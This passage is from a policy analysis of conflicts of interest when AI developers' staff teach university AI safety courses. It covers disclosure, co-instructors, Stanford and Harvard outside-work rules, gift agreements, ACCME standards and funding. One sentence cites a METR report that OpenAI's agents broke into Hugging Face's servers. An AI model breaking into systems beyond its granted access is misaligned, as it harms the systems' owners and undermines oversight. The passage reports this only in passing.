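Laws that require disclosure of drug companies' payments to doctors have also had mixed effects, according to *Keeping a Clean Reputation*. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. But a federal law had little effect on average payments and led companies to pay larger sums to fewer doctors. If AI developers responded the same way, disclosure rules could discourage speaking fees but leave universities with a few much closer ties to developers.

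Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. Cain and Banker describe experiments in which people followed advice they distrusted because they did not want to seem to accuse the adviser of bias. The pressure eased when people could reject the advice privately or had an excuse for doing so other than distrust. It may be greater for students who need a grade from the lecturer and perhaps a reference, but instructors can give them both a private way to disagree and an excuse other than distrust.

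### Changes to the course

An instructor who works for a developer could share the course with someone who has no such ties. The co-instructor could correct the instructor's unconscious bias and discuss matters that a developer's employee has to avoid. Some of the best evidence for this comes from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), a paper on disclosure, which found that people discounted biased advice more adequately when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice. This suggests that the co-instructor should respond in the same session and not just teach a separate half of the course. The co-instructor also has to be free to disagree, and a junior colleague hoping for the instructor's support may not be. The main drawback is that this takes up a second person's teaching time.

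Inviting speakers who disagree is a less expensive safeguard. It helps when an instructor's contacts come mainly from one company, as Barak's did, and it can partly offset a selection effect. Harvard Law School's *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) invites guests to represent three groups: "accelerationists", who expect AI to improve life dramatically; "safetyists", who worry about catastrophic risks; and "skeptics", who doubt that AI will be so transformative and want to focus on existing problems such as bias. Students compare the assumptions behind these views.

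However, speakers with different opinions may still have the same interests. An accelerationist and a safety advocate could both work for Anthropic and agree that it should keep building advanced models. An instructor worried about developer influence would also need to invite a speaker who thinks Anthropic should stop. Barak invited Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent critic of OpenAI, in 2026, so an instructor's tie to a developer need not prevent such an invitation.

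Instructors can also assign criticism of their own employers. This directly counters gratitude and the temptation to leave out awkward subjects, and an employee can usually assign published criticism without revealing anything confidential. An OpenAI employee could have students read METR's report on how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, then ask half the class to argue that OpenAI should have stopped deploying such agents. The assignment would give those students an excuse to criticise the company. The experiments on pressure to follow advice suggest that this would help, although they were not about classrooms.

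Princeton's 2025 seminar, *AI Safety & Alignment*, shows how to organise such an exercise. One student takes up to eight minutes to summarise a paper, two others criticise it and two more defend it. The critics have to be precise, for example by naming the experiments that are missing rather than just calling the existing ones unconvincing. The whole class then joins in, and the instructors later share how the audience scored the paper before and after the debate.

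The scores measure whether the debate changed students' minds, but a skilful speaker can persuade a class of something false. The format is also designed to test whether a paper's evidence supports its claims, not whether a company should be doing the work. When Barak visited Princeton, he spoke about deliberative alignment, but the papers suggested for the debate that followed were on other subjects, such as military decisions and manipulation by AI. An instructor who wanted students to challenge a guest could have them debate the guest's own paper, preferably with the guest present.

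Students who hope to work for the guest's company might speak more freely if the discussion were not recorded. However, few of Barak's students objected to recording, and without it outsiders could not check that part of the course for bias. A sensible compromise would be to record the lecture but not the questions, and to let students submit some questions anonymously.

Students can work with models from several developers, including models they can download and run themselves. This makes a class less dependent on any one company's goodwill and lets students see whether a safeguard that works on one model fails on another. Students can also examine the inner workings of the models they download. But they may still have to use a particular company's model to check that company's claims, and learning several sets of tools takes time.

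A department can ask an outside expert to review the syllabus for omissions that students, and perhaps the instructor, would miss. The reviewer should consider the reading list as a whole, because the selection can be biased even if each reading is sound. The reviewer could also watch a few lecture recordings to judge the emphasis. Ideally the reviewer would have no ties to AI developers, but a small field may have few such people, and a reviewer funded by an AI safety foundation would have a different bias.

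### Rules on outside jobs

Instructors can choose whether to adopt these measures, whereas university rules apply even to those who see no need for them. The most familiar rules limit how much time staff spend on outside work. Stanford University's *Consulting and Other Outside Professional Activities* allows full-time faculty to consult for up to 13 days per quarter. Harvard Medical School allows 20% of professional time, or one day a week. The Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *Policies Relating to Research and Other Professional Activities*, which covers Harvard's computer scientists, has a more general rule that full-time members must give the university their "primary professional loyalty". Time limits protect students from absent lecturers, but one day a week of outside work is enough to give a lecturer a second income and a duty of confidentiality.

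Stanford University's *Policy on Conflict of Interest and Conflict of Commitment* is stricter about outside employment than about consulting. Full-time staff normally may not take a job at another organisation, and anyone granted an exception would probably have to go on leave. Part-time staff may have a second job if it is separate from their Stanford duties and the two together do not exceed full-time work. A full-time professor therefore could not normally teach at Stanford while employed by OpenAI, but could while consulting for it.

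Some of Stanford's other rules apply more directly to teaching. Faculty must be open with students about their outside activities and about third parties who could benefit from their work. They may not promote the products of a company they have outside ties to, or involve its employees in their teaching. Read literally, this would stop a professor who consults for Anthropic from inviting an Anthropic employee to lecture, but not someone from OpenAI. Faculty also may not use students to support their outside work. That could rule out an exercise like the one at Harvard in which students wrote model specifications that might inform Barak's thinking about OpenAI's own specification.

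These rules could limit several sources of bias, including gratitude, convenience in choosing speakers and use of the class for a company's benefit. It is hard for outsiders to tell how well they work, because Stanford generally keeps disclosures and its plans for managing conflicts confidential. For example, the public can't easily find out how Stanford has handled Marco Pavone's job at NVIDIA, though the arrangement may be proper. Stanford may have better evidence, since a vice provost reports to its Committee on Research each year on how effective the policy is.

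For any course that assesses a company's products, Stanford could publish the instructor's ties to that company and the steps the university has taken to manage them. This would make the policy more useful to students without publishing everyone's finances.

### Gift agreements and the professors' principles

A university can guard against direct control by publishing its gift agreements in full. Students and staff could then see whether a developer may approve lecturers, inspect slides or stop paying if it dislikes the course. The evidence comes from individual cases. After lecturers at two universities in North Carolina objected to BB&T's terms, the bank let instructors decide whether to teach *Atlas Shrugged*. But at George Mason University and the Technical University of Munich, public assurances of independence left out important powers the donors had reserved.

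Publishing a funding agreement would not reveal an informal understanding. For example, a dean at George Mason told a donor's representative about a faculty vote to hire someone, which could happen without a contract requiring it. A published agreement also doesn't show which instructors the donor decided not to support. Publication works best when lecturers can read the terms before the university signs, because objecting afterwards may mean returning money that the department has already spent.

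The AAUP's *Recommended Principles to Guide Academy-Industry Relationships* (2014) covers what such agreements should contain. Much of it is about research, patents and publication, but some principles apply to teaching. The AAUP recommends that academics have exclusive control over course content, classroom teaching and hiring, and a majority on any committee they share with a sponsor. It also recommends that a professor with a significant financial interest in a student's research not be solely responsible for judging that student's progress towards a degree. The principles include grievance procedures for students as well as staff, and the AAUP offers wording for faculty handbooks and union contracts.

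The Koch agreements at George Mason show why an academic majority on a hiring committee is not enough. The donor could name only two of the five members, so academics could have kept a majority, but they did not have exclusive control over hiring. The rule on assessment would be just as useful for an AI safety course. If an OpenAI employee supervised a student who found a serious flaw in an OpenAI model, a second marker could make sure that the student did not lose marks for it.

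The principles are recommendations, so they protect instructors and students only where a university adopts and enforces them. The main argument for them is that they would have prohibited arrangements that caused trouble elsewhere. That is weaker evidence than a comparison between universities that did and did not adopt them.

### What medicine's rules would allow

Stricter rules apply to the courses doctors take after qualifying. In the United States, the Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME) accredits the organisations that run these courses. Its *Standards for Integrity and Independence in Accredited Continuing Education* (2020) generally bar owners and employees of companies that mainly make or sell healthcare products from planning or teaching an accredited course. ACCME reasons that disclosure cannot resolve the conflict of interest, because these people have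 a legal duty to act in the company's interests.

ACCME allows three exceptions. An employee may teach content unrelated to the company's business or products. An employee may also teach basic science or research methods, but may not make recommendations about patient care. A technician may show people how to use a device safely, but may not advise them whether or when to use it.

Consultants may teach under less strict conditions. They must report every financial tie to such companies from the past 24 months, however small. If a tie is relevant, the course provider must take steps to prevent bias before the consultant starts work and tell learners about it before the course begins.

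These standards do not cover university AI safety courses, and ACCME lists software developers among the organisations it can accredit. But a university could write its own version by replacing "healthcare products" with "AI models". ACCME's *Case Scenarios* (2025) applies the exceptions to 14 imaginary cases, some of which closely resemble situations that could arise if an OpenAI employee offered to teach AI safety under such rules.

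| What the OpenAI employee wants to do | Allowed? | Closest medical rule or case |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the topics, readings and guests | No | Employees may not plan a course related to their company's products |
| Present safety results for a model that OpenAI has released | No | A company's chief medical officer may not present safety data from its drug's first clinical trial |
| Chair a session where others present ways to jailbreak chatbots | No | The part-owner of a company that makes a knee-surgery device may not moderate a session on similar techniques |
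| Present early experiments on a small research model | Probably | Part-owners of a company may present its results from animal studies |
| Show students how to run experiments with OpenAI's software | Yes, without recommending it | An inventor may demonstrate a hair-grafting device without discussing whether to use it |
| Teach a session on the history of nuclear treaties | Probably | A vaccine company's employee may speak about the logistics of supply chains |

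The employee could contribute to the course but not run it. Many guest lecturers would face the same restrictions. In 2025, eight of the 11 named guests on Barak's course worked for AI developers. Four of them spoke about interpretability and might qualify under the exception for basic research if they did not recommend their companies' safeguards. The others spoke about content policies, economic effects, jailbreaks and security, which are much closer to their employers' business.

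Students would lose a good deal if universities barred lecturers with company ties. Barak could not have taught Harvard's first AI safety course, and it is not clear that anyone else would have taught it that year. Another lecturer could still assign OpenAI's papers and explain deliberative alignment, but students could not ask one of its inventors in class what went wrong during its development. The loss would be smaller at a university with several qualified lecturers without such ties, and smaller for mathematical topics than for the newest safeguards, which outsiders know less about.

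The university could recover some of this by inviting company employees to optional sessions that do not count towards the course. ACCME permits something similar if organisers clearly label the unaccredited session and, when both sessions use the same room, leave at least 30 minutes between them. Students could then question OpenAI's researchers without OpenAI having any part in the syllabus or the grades.

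Applying ACCME's distinction between employees and consultants to AI safety teaching would produce some odd results. In one of ACCME's cases, the leader of a course on an ultrasound device consults for the manufacturer and sits on its board. ACCME allows this, with disclosure and steps to prevent bias, because the person is neither an employee nor an owner. By the same reasoning, a member of OpenAI's board could teach a whole AI safety course but a junior OpenAI engineer could not, even though the board member might have a stronger interest in the company's success.

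Share ownership raises a similar problem. ACCME counts anyone with shares in a private company as an owner, and Washington University in St. Louis' *FAQ* explains that this includes people who hold only stock options. Under an AI version of the rule, a lecturer with shares in a privately held developer could not teach the course. If the developer went public, the same lecturer could teach with disclosure and safeguards, even though the shares would give them just as much reason to favour the company.

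Companies may still support accredited medical courses with money or equipment. The provider must sign an agreement before the course starts, decide how to use the support and tell learners where it came from. It needs learners' consent before giving their names or contact details to the company. Under the same rules, OpenAI could donate credits for a university to distribute in an AI safety course, but could not pay a guest lecturer directly or receive a list of students to recruit without their consent. These rules are stricter than the membership terms at Stanford's centre, where companies pay partly for access to students.

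The standards address direct control, confidentiality and employees' loyalty to their companies. ACCME justifies the ban on employees by their legal duties rather than by a measured reduction in bias. The nearest evidence of an effect on learners is that gift restrictions at medical schools reduced later prescribing of two out of three new drugs, but that study covered gifts to students, not who taught them.

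A university could adopt a milder rule that bars developers' employees from leading sessions, or grading work, on their own company's models or on laws that would restrict the company. The employees could teach the rest of the course with an independent co-instructor. Students would still get most of the employees' expertise, and the restrictions would apply where an employee has the most to gain. But the rule would not prevent subtler bias, such as a syllabus that treats better training methods as the natural answer to every risk.

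### Who should pay

Even a course with no company employees may depend on company money. Pooled funds, public grants, philanthropy and the university's own budget each reduce that dependence in a different way.

| Source | Main benefit | Main cost | Remaining conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund with independent selection | No single company chooses the instructor or can easily expect a favour in return | Staff and reviewers to run a competition | Dependence on the industry as a whole, and reviewers with industry ties |
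| Public grants | No need for company money | Taxpayers' money, and time spent on applications | Governments' own interest in AI, and a tendency to reward people whom companies have already helped |
| Philanthropy | Quick grants without a company's commercial conditions | Little for the university, but courses may end when the grants do | Donors' views on which risks matter, and their shares in developers |
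| University budget | No outside funder can withdraw support for the course | Less money for other teaching | The university's other gifts and partnerships |

A pooled fund protects instructors best if companies cannot choose recipients or reclaim their money after an unwelcome lecture. The Alignment Project left selection to the UK AI Security Institute, but the project funds research, and its procedure would be too elaborate for most courses. A teaching fund could require only a short outline and a budget, as Open Philanthropy did, and choose by lottery among the proposals that meet its standards.

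The simulations of industry-funded research offer some support for a lottery, since a company found it harder to pull scientists towards the wrong answer when another funder chose at random. They also suggest that a public body should not award teaching grants solely on the number of publications, because company support may explain some of an academic's output. Another drawback of public money is that it depends on political priorities.

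Philanthropy has the best record of paying for AI safety courses. Open Philanthropy's preference for catastrophic risks offset a possible bias in company funding toward neglecting them, but could have led courses to overemphasize them. A university could reduce this risk by combining grants from foundations with different priorities, such as extinction and discrimination, and letting the instructor decide how to divide class time. The university should also ask whether a foundation's donors hold shares in an AI developer, since the foundation's name may not reveal this.

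Instructors have the most freedom from funders when the university pays for a course from its own budget, and that budget need not cover everything. Salaries are the largest expense, but many universities already pay lecturers who could teach the subject. Computing can be cheap; the budget for final projects on Barak's course was at most about $11,500. If a department paid this itself, students would have one less reason to build their projects on a particular company's models.

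The university would find it harder to remove its own interest in keeping developers happy. Its engineering school may want a new laboratory from the same company that a lecturer is criticising. Paying the lecturer from general funds helps only if the people seeking the laboratory have no say over whether the course continues.
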